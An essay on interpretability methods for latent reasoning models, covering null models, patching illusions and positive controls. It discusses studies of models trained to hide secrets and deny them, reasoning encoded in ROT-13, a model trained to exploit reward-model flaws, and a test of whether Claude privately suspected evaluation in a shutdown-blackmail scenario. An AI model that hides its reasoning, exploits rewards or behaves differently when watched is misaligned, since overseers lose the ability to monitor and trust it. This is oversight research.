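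In another experiment, Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions within each latent thought that most affect the model's loss. They calculated the gradients of the loss with respect to the latent thoughts and kept enough directions to cover 95% of the gradients' squared size. They then removed the part of the latent thought along those directions, or multiplied it by up to 100. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random directions.

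For arithmetic, removing the sensitive directions lowered accuracy in every model, and removing the random ones had no effect. But the control matches the number of directions, not the amount removed. In GPT-2 Small, a random set of *k* directions accounts for an average of only *k*/768 of a vector's squared length. If the sensitive directions accounted for much more, removing them also changed the vector more. Amplifying the sensitive directions changed about as many answers as amplifying the random ones.

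For the graph puzzles, removing the sensitive directions didn't affect accuracy, but in Coconut and the pause control, strongly amplifying them changed significantly more answers than amplifying random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree, and that models don't simply bypass them. I think this is too generous for the graph puzzles. The experiment shows that these directions can change an answer when amplified to many times their usual size, but not that they affect answers in normal use. The paper itself cautions that interventions can push a model into unusual states and that influence on behaviour isn't proof of a mechanism.

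### When two routes lead to the same answer

Interventions can also miss a cause. If a network has two ways to reach an answer and either is enough, removing one may change nothing. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of the units is 1.

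| Intervention | Y when X = 0 | Y when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting A to 0 produces no change, so a researcher may conclude that the network doesn't use A. Setting B to 0 would suggest the same about B. The explanations "only A matters", "only B matters" and "both matter" all reproduce the network's normal behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help a researcher choose between the first two, because A and B are interchangeable.

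When X is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, which rules out the hypothesis that only B matters. Setting B to 1 rules out the hypothesis that only A matters in the same way. Setting A to 1 amounts to patching in its value from a donor where X is 1. The opposite patch, from a donor where X is 0 into a run where X is 1, would be the same as removing A and would again leave the output unchanged, so it is worth patching each pair of problems in both directions.

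Carmen's model has plenty of room for this. The number 30 is in the lens's top ten at latent thoughts 0, 1 and 5, and the question still contains the 10 and the 3. If patching latent thought 1 alone doesn't produce 90, the model may be taking the 30 from somewhere else. The researcher should then patch all three positions together before concluding that the model ignores the number. (In the two-unit network we know where the copies are. In a real one, finding them all may be the hardest part.)

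To keep the model from getting the answer directly from the prompt, Cywiński and colleagues averaged the prompt's activations over 50 versions of each problem with different numbers. The model could still identify the type of problem, but it almost never answered correctly. Supplying the original latent thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Latent thoughts averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, while those from problems with different values didn't help. So the intermediate values were sometimes enough on their own, but much of the model's normal accuracy depended on the prompt.

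### Testing a whole circuit

Some claims are about a circuit, a small part of a network that supposedly does most of the computation for a task. In Carmen's case, someone might claim that latent thoughts 1 and 4 hold the two products and that the rest are unimportant.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three expectations about circuits into statistical tests. A circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be localized in the circuit, and the circuit should have no unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into a model by hand, passed, but those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria only to varying degrees. If the synthetic circuits had also fallen short, the tests might have been too strict for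 any circuit to pass.

A natural null for a circuit is a random circuit of the same size. If deleting random parts of the network does as much damage as deleting the claimed circuit, there is no reason to single that circuit out. But the six latent thoughts in Carmen's model make only 15 possible pairs, so even if thoughts 1 and 4 are the most important pair, the p-value can't be lower than 1/15, or about 0.067. Averaging over more problems doesn't lower this limit. Treating each of the 12 layers at each position as a separate part gives 72 parts and 2,556 pairs, which is enough for a proper test.

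### Patches that create a new pathway

Patching a single direction can also produce the predicted answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

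The output always equals *x*, which reaches it through *h*₃. The unit *h*₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit *h*₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

Suppose *x* is 30 and the donor's input is 50. Patching along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ changes the hidden values from (30, 0, 30) to (40, 10, 30), and the output becomes 2 × 10 + 30 = 50. The patch produces the predicted answer without changing *h*₃, the unit that carries the signal, because the variation in *h*₁ switches on *h*₂.

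To look for this in a real model, they gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to somebody. The model should name the recipient, "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it has a desired effect. In this case, the patch was meant to make the model treat the two names as if they had appeared in the opposite order, so that it would prefer "John".

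They searched in the MLP in layer 8 and in the full activation that leaves layer 8. The MLP expands its input to 3,072 numbers and then multiplies them by a matrix to get back to 768. That matrix discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, so there is a lot of room for disconnected directions. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

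| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part, which can't affect the output by itself, eliminated most of the effect. Patching the entire MLP activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. After layer 8, all three patches worked. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, the search could also find a direction with an even stronger effect.

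In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to calling this an illusion. They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and point out that *h*₃, the direction that really carries the signal in the small network, fails the same check. Removing its disconnected part leaves only 20% of its effect, so the patch from 30 to 50 would give 34.

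The 34 comes from leaving the direction shorter after removing part of it. If we rescale the remainder to length 1, the patch gives 50 again. But then the misleading direction also passes, because both directions leave the same remainder, (0, 2, 1). The small network has only one output, so it is too simple for this check to separate the two cases.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. In their own work on another model, patches had the predicted effect about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several parts of a network often contribute to one decision, so a part that shifts the model's preference halfway can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself.

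The contrast between 46.7% and −8% is a good reason to patch the entire component as well as the chosen direction. If only the direction patch works, the researcher has probably created a combination of values that the model never produces. Replacing a whole latent thought with a real one from another problem avoids this risk. For decoded arithmetic, I would also use Wu and colleagues' measure, because a claim about 90 should be judged by how often the model outputs 90.

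### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

To test whether a network implements an entire algorithm, such as "multiply twice, then add", researchers in causal abstraction look for an alignment map, φ, that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. They translate two activations with φ, swap one variable between them, translate back and run the rest of the network. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. DAS is a version in which φ is linear.

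Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible function, it can match any algorithm to any network under fairly mild assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always give different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues have shown holds almost surely for transformers. Since the activations then identify the input, a flexible enough φ can distinguish the problems and translate the swap into whatever activation produces the required answer, thereby doing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

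This can happen in practice. On the same kind of task about names, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy when φ was sufficiently complex. They matched the algorithm perfectly on this test even though they had learned nothing. On a separate task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, a small random network reached over 80%. These scores come from examples that φ was not trained on, so memorization can't explain them.

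Linear maps were much less likely to give misleadingly high scores. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect score only when training was complete, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability at the task. Even the complex maps scored only around 50% on one of the algorithms for the equality task, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited size. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data.

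Requiring linear maps isn't a complete solution, because networks may store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. As with probes, nobody has a principled rule for how complex the map should be. A researcher can at least repeat the search on networks with random weights, using the same kind of map and the same amount of data, and report the difference in interchange-intervention accuracy. In the Carmen example, this comparison applies when a researcher trains a direction or a map to turn 30 into 50. Swapping in an unaltered latent thought from another problem requires no training, so an overly flexible map can't explain the 90.

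## Checking sensitivity and reaching a verdict

When a readout fails to beat its null models, the claimed reasoning may be absent, or the readout may be unable to detect it. To tell which, researchers need a positive control, a case where they already know the hidden reasoning and can check whether the same readout finds it.

### What a negative result is worth

Suppose a test has a 5% chance of a positive result when there is no hidden reasoning. Its power is the chance of a positive result when there is some. A negative result multiplies the odds that there is no hidden reasoning by

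(1 − 0.05) / (1 − power)

If the power is 20%, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.2, so the result hardly matters. If it is 90%, they rise by a factor of 9.5. Researchers can't estimate the power without known cases.

Known cases also show how large a margin to expect. Suppose a readout beats its strongest null by 50 percentage points on known reasoning and by 1 point on a new model, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 6. The new model shows at most about an eighth of the effect seen on known reasoning. If the interval ran from −20 to 22, the experiment would have been too small.

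### Reasoning written in a cipher

ROT-13 is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so "capital" becomes "pncvgny". Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in ROT-13 and its answers in English. Anyone who knows the cipher can recover the true reasoning and compare it with a decoder's output.

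The test had 50 questions that each needed two intermediate steps. To name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, for example, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. It answered 72% of the questions correctly. If small misspellings are allowed, its coded reasoning included the right person's name in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%.

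The decoder worked without the key to the cipher:

1. At each position in the coded reasoning, take the logit lens's top token at layer 58, dropping repeats.
2. Discard tokens that the lens ranks first with low confidence.
3. Have a small language model rewrite what is left as readable English.

A larger model then scored the result from 0 to 10 for its similarity to the true reasoning. The lens was most accurate around layer 58, and transcripts from that layer scored much higher than those from layer 40. Discarding the low-confidence tokens improved the score significantly.

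Fang and Marks included two baselines, the score for the raw cipher text and the score for the reasoning from two randomly chosen questions. The second is fairly hard to beat, because every question asks for a state capital and the model reasons about them all similarly. A text-only predictor would be even harder to beat, since most language models could write plausible reasoning about Sally Ride from the question alone.

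The model that rewrote the tokens did add things of its own. Its version of the Sally Ride reasoning gave her year of birth as 1951, which is correct but appears in neither the lens's output nor the true reasoning. For a question about the secretary of state in 2009, it described Condoleezza Rice serving under George W. Bush, while the true reasoning named only Hillary Clinton. (The lens had shown "Cond" several times, so the target model may have briefly considered Rice.)

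The experiment also shows how a readout can miss information that is there. Fang and Marks built probes for particular people and states, which worked best around layer 20, long before the lens became accurate. Someone who had tried only the lens, and only at layer 40, might have concluded that the model had stopped representing its reasoning in English.

This is a positive control for translating words that a model is about to write in code. Carmen's model writes no steps, so success here doesn't show that the lens can find unwritten steps.

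### Secrets trained into a model

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, a separate study from the CODI patching experiments, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while refusing to reveal it. The Taboo models give hints about a secret word. The User Gender models tailor their advice to a man or a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. The Secret Side Constraint model follows an extra instruction written in Base64 in the prompt. Base64 is a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits.

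They first checked that the models used their secrets. For example, when they asked a Taboo model to give hints about a word of its choice, it consistently chose the secret one. Without such a check, a failed readout could just mean that the training hadn't worked.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on these models and compared them with earlier white-box methods, which also use a model's activations. On Taboo, the oracles found the secret word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method. On the Side Constraint task, the oracles scored 59%, against 52% for the best earlier method. On User Gender, where guessing gives 50%, the oracles scored 97%.

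The best black-box method was to write the beginning of a message, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. Methods of this kind succeeded more than 90% of the time on the User Gender and Side Constraint tasks. The oracle did as well as or better than the best black-box method on Taboo and User Gender, but clearly worse on Side Constraint. Researchers who only want the secret may therefore not need the activations, though this matters less if they want to show that an oracle can read them.

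The three tasks aren't equally good controls. The Side Constraint secret is in the prompt, so an oracle could recover the coded text from the activations and decode it. The other two secrets are only in the weights, which rules out text inversion from the prompt. The oracle was also trained on the original model, before any secret was added, so it couldn't have learned the secret word from its own training.

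An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues lacks this second safeguard. They used a natural language autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. The autoencoder's descriptions helped an AI investigator find this motive without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably do so. But the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, started as a copy of the audited model, so some of what it wrote could have come from its own weights.

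Cywiński and colleagues ran a useful null for their white-box tools by applying them to the original model without the secret. The tools gave no benefit, or even misled the investigator, except on the Side Constraint task, where the original model could already decode some Base64.

A readout can fail even when the model has a planted secret. A model that refuses to answer may not need to use its secret, and Cywiński and colleagues attribute the poor results of white-box tools on Taboo to this. The choice of activations also matters. An oracle with narrower training found the Taboo word 4.4% of the time from all the activations in the prompt, and 21.6% of the time from a single activation where the model's reply begins.

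It can also be unclear what a perfect score would be. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on shuffled facts about invented people, following Li and colleagues. For the open models, their oracles recovered about 14% of the facts from a prompt that contained only a name, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. But the target models answered only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about these facts correctly, even though they answered over 80% of open questions correctly. The oracles may have missed some facts, or the name alone may not have activated them in the target models.

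### How closely planted cases resemble real ones

Narrow fine-tuning can make planted secrets unusually easy to find. For an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo models without any unrelated conversations, which made white-box tools look unrealistically effective. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated data, but their models still learned each secret in a single round of fine-tuning. They warn that secrets that emerge over a long, varied training process may be spread more widely through the network.

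The cipher has a similar weakness. Fang and Marks trained their model on translations of reasoning it would otherwise have written in English, and changed relatively little of the network. This probably encouraged the model to keep representing the reasoning in English and convert it to the cipher near the end of the network. A code that a model develops by itself under reinforcement learning might not correspond to English words.

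The Taboo word is also the same for every prompt, while an intermediate result such as Carmen's 30 belongs to one problem and may matter only for a moment. An oracle that finds "gold" could therefore still be poor at finding intermediate results. A better positive control for decoded arithmetic is a task with only one possible sequence of steps, such as the chain of multiplications that Liang and Pan gave CODI, in a model shown to need those steps.

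Researchers can also look for natural cases with independent evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this interpretation. It showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude read the problem, and that this feature outweighed one for the tool's 92. Cases like this are closer to what researchers want to decode, but it is hard to collect many of them, and the evidence about them is less certain than it is for a secret someone planted.

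### Reporting the margin

Researchers should test a readout and its null on the same problems and compare the results problem by problem. For example, a researcher might select 200 problems whose solutions are hard to guess from the question, then count how often the lens and a text-only predictor each find the trace.

| | Predictor finds it | Predictor misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds it | 90 | 30 |
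| Lens misses it | 10 | 70 |

The lens finds 120 traces and the predictor 100, so the margin is 20 problems, or 10 percentage points. The 160 problems on which they agree don't affect it. If *b* is the number only the lens gets right, *c* the number only the null gets right and *n* the total, the standard error of the margin is approximately

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With *b* = 30 and *c* = 10, the standard error is 3.1 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 4 to 16 points. If the researcher had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of problems, the interval would have run from about 0.3 to 19.7 points. The paired interval is narrower because some problems are easy for both methods and others are hard for both.

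The same data also allow an exact McNemar's test. If the two methods were equally good, each of the 40 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either method, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would have a probability of about 0.002.

As with permutation tests, the researcher has to keep different wordings of the same problem together when calculating the interval. The interval applies to only one trained model, so a claim about Coconut in general needs results from several trained models.

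Now suppose the same lens finds 118 traces in a pause control. Twenty traces appear only in Coconut and 18 only in the control, so Coconut's margin is 1 point, with an interval from −5 to 7. If the Coconut result also beats the shuffled-trace and random-weight baselines, the researcher can claim that the trained model computed the steps, but not that the feedback loop produced them.

| What to report | In the example |
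|---|---|
| Raw score | 120 of 200 problems (60%) |
| Strongest null for the claim | Text-only predictor, 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Margin and 95% interval | 10 points (4 to 16) |
| Next null, which the readout did not beat | Pause control, 1 point (−5 to 7) |
| Analyses tried | Every layer, position and matching rule, including abandoned ones |
| Strongest surviving claim | The trained model computed the steps |

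The number of analyses affects the interval as well as the p-value, since an uncorrected search also inflates the margin. Using several nulls requires no correction if the readout must beat all of them, because each extra null makes a false claim less likely to survive. A correction is necessary if beating any one of them would count as success.

### Choosing the nulls in advance

A researcher who already knows the readout's score can easily settle on a null that the readout beats. In Aswal and colleagues' experiments, for example, the GPT-2 version of CODI beat a plain GPT-2 by 41 points and lost to the pause control by 21. A researcher could accurately report either comparison.

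It is best to write down the claim, the test statistic, the nulls and the rule for matching steps before looking at the results. The plan should also state how well the readout must do on the positive control for a negative result to count.

If someone thinks of a better null later, it can still be run, since adding a harder null makes the test stricter. The problem is dropping a null after seeing that the readout lost to it, which a written plan makes obvious.

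### Are latent thoughts faithful encodings of reasoning?

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They conclude that latent thoughts are "compressed, faithful representations of reasoning steps" and that the early ones affect the answer particularly strongly. The table lists their main evidence.

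| Evidence | Controls they ran | Main nulls missing | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent thoughts and written steps have a similar geometry | None | Shuffled pairs, random weights | None yet |
| A linear map predicts a written step's activation from latent thoughts | The same vectors without the map | Predicting the average activation, shuffled pairs | Readable, if it beats the average |
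| The lens's top token matches the step 38% of the time | Random guessing | The most common tokens, steps from other problems, a text-only predictor | Readable, provisionally |
| Removing all latent thoughts changes 10.7% of answers | Keeping the first one (8.7%) | A pause control, averaged latent thoughts | Some answers depend on something at those positions |
| Small edits change 21.5% to 24.1% of answers | Keeping the vector's length the same | Equally large random edits | Latent thoughts can affect answers |
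| Another problem's latent thoughts change 2.5% of answers | Swapping written reasoning (95.0%) | Donors with known intermediate results | Counts against the claim that answers depend on the decoded steps |

The first row uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when problems that are close together in one set of activations are also close together in the other. Chang and colleagues calculated it on batches of 64 steps. With so few steps and so many dimensions, CKA can be high even when the two sets are unrelated. For 64 pairs of unrelated random vectors with 4,096 independent entries each, the formula gives about 4096/(4096 + 64), or 0.98. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so their chance level should be lower, but measuring it would require a shuffle.

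The linear map raised the cosine similarity by 0.61 compared with using no map. Using no map is an easy baseline to beat because latent thoughts and written steps occupy different regions of the activation space. A map that always output the average written step might achieve much of the same improvement without carrying any information about the problem.

They also trained a small network to give each vector a score, with scores falling from the question to the answer, and the scores fell at every step in 99.0% of cases. They take this as evidence of a steady descent towards the solution. But the network could learn to recognize each vector's position and ignore its content. They could test this by training it on the same vectors in another fixed order and checking whether it did equally well.

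The swap is the most informative experiment because it includes a positive control. When Chang and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with reasoning from another problem (the donor), 95.0% of answers changed, so the method can detect reasoning that the answer depends on. When they swapped latent thoughts, 97.5% of answers stayed the same. They emphasize instead that the latent swap shifted the model towards the donor's answer 48.3% of the time, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. If 48.3% is the share of cases in which the donor's answer became more likely, chance alone would give about 50%.

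Finally, they used their findings to adjust latent thoughts while the models ran. Accuracy rose in every setting they tried, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. This consistency is encouraging, and they kept the same settings for other models and datasets. However, they don't report confidence intervals or compare their adjustments with random ones. The largest gain, on the GSM8K arithmetic test, is a net increase of about 24 correct answers out of 1,319. By McNemar's test, it is significant only if fewer than about 150 answers changed between right and wrong. The validation accuracies they list for choosing the settings also match their test results, including 50.4% for the unmodified model and 52.2% for the best adjustment. They may have listed the test results in both places, but if they chose the settings on the test problems, the gains for that model are probably too high.

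The evidence therefore supports at most the claim that some information about the steps is readable. "Faithful" is a much stronger claim, and the swap experiment counts against it.

### Did Claude privately believe it was being tested?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. One test checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations included the idea that someone had constructed the scenario to manipulate it.

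To measure this, they took 50 random tokens from each of Claude's transcripts and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. Another model checked whether each description referred to an evaluation, and they flagged a transcript if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model 97% of the time.

Nobody can observe directly what Claude believes, so they corroborated the finding by changing things that ought to make Claude more or less suspicious.

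| Evidence | Controls they ran | Main nulls missing | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verbalizer flags tests more often than ordinary use | Coding sessions, ordinary conversations and harmful requests from real users | A text-only predictor, text inversion | Readable |
| Steering towards or away from awareness raises or lowers the rate | No steering, and steering in the opposite direction | An equally large random direction | Readable |
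| More realistic prompts give equal or lower rates | The original version of each prompt | A text-only predictor on both versions | Readable |

These are good controls. The harmful requests, for example, test whether the verbalizer mentions evaluations whenever a conversation is unpleasant. The study also uses a paired design, comparing each prompt with its own rewritten version. The rate was the same or lower for all eleven rewritten evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise.

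The verbalizer flagged 2 of the 50 coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this rate as the approximate noise level. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those Claude never said it suspected a test. But the 95% interval for 2 out of 50 runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate only slightly above 5% isn't clearly different from ordinary use.

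Flagging a transcript when any one of its 50 descriptions mentions an evaluation also magnifies small errors. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of mentioning an evaluation by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged. If the chance were 1%, about 39% would be flagged. A modest tendency to mention evaluations when the text looks like an exam question could therefore produce a large difference in flag rates between tests and ordinary use.

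The missing text-only predictor matters for the same reason. Some of the flagged descriptions named a benchmark or mentioned its question format. The verbalizer started as a copy of Claude, so it could recognize a well-known benchmark from the text it recovered, even if Claude had not. In its summary of the work on activation oracles, Anthropic warns that an oracle may conclude that a user is Irish from several things the model noticed, even if the model never drew that conclusion. Making the prompt more realistic removes clues for the verbalizer as well as for Claude.

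Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider asking Claude afterwards whether a transcript came from a test. They prefer the verbalizer because a follow-up question would let Claude draw new conclusions from the whole text, and because a deceptive model might lie. They speculate that a verbalizer given only one activation is less able to add its own conclusions. These are reasons to want a readout, but the follow-up question would still be a useful baseline.

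Steering avoids the problem of clues in the text because the prompt stays the same. But the researchers made the steering direction by comparing two similar prompts, only one of which told Claude it was being tested. Adding that direction puts the idea of a test into the activations, so the experiment is best understood as a positive control, which the verbalizer passed. Subtracting the direction is more relevant to the unmodified model, and it lowered the rate.

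The blackmail test is another positive control, and the verbalizer did worse on it. Claude wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the verbalizer flagged. The verbalizer's descriptions didn't mention an evaluation even right next to those statements. A low rate of flagged transcripts is therefore weak evidence that Claude is unaware of being tested.

The experiments give good evidence that information about being tested can be read from Claude's activations when Claude doesn't mention it, but they don't establish that Claude had itself concluded that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are careful about part of this. They claim only that the measurements move in the same direction as Claude's suspicion, and say that a rate of 20% doesn't mean Claude is 20% sure. But "believed" still suggests something that affects what Claude does, and these experiments measured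 awareness, not its effect on behaviour.

A stronger test would run the same transcripts through two versions of Claude, one ordinary and one trained to treat every conversation as real. Because both versions would read identical text, text inversion couldn't explain a difference in the results. The researchers could then reduce the ordinary version's awareness of being tested and see whether it still declined to blackmail Kyle.
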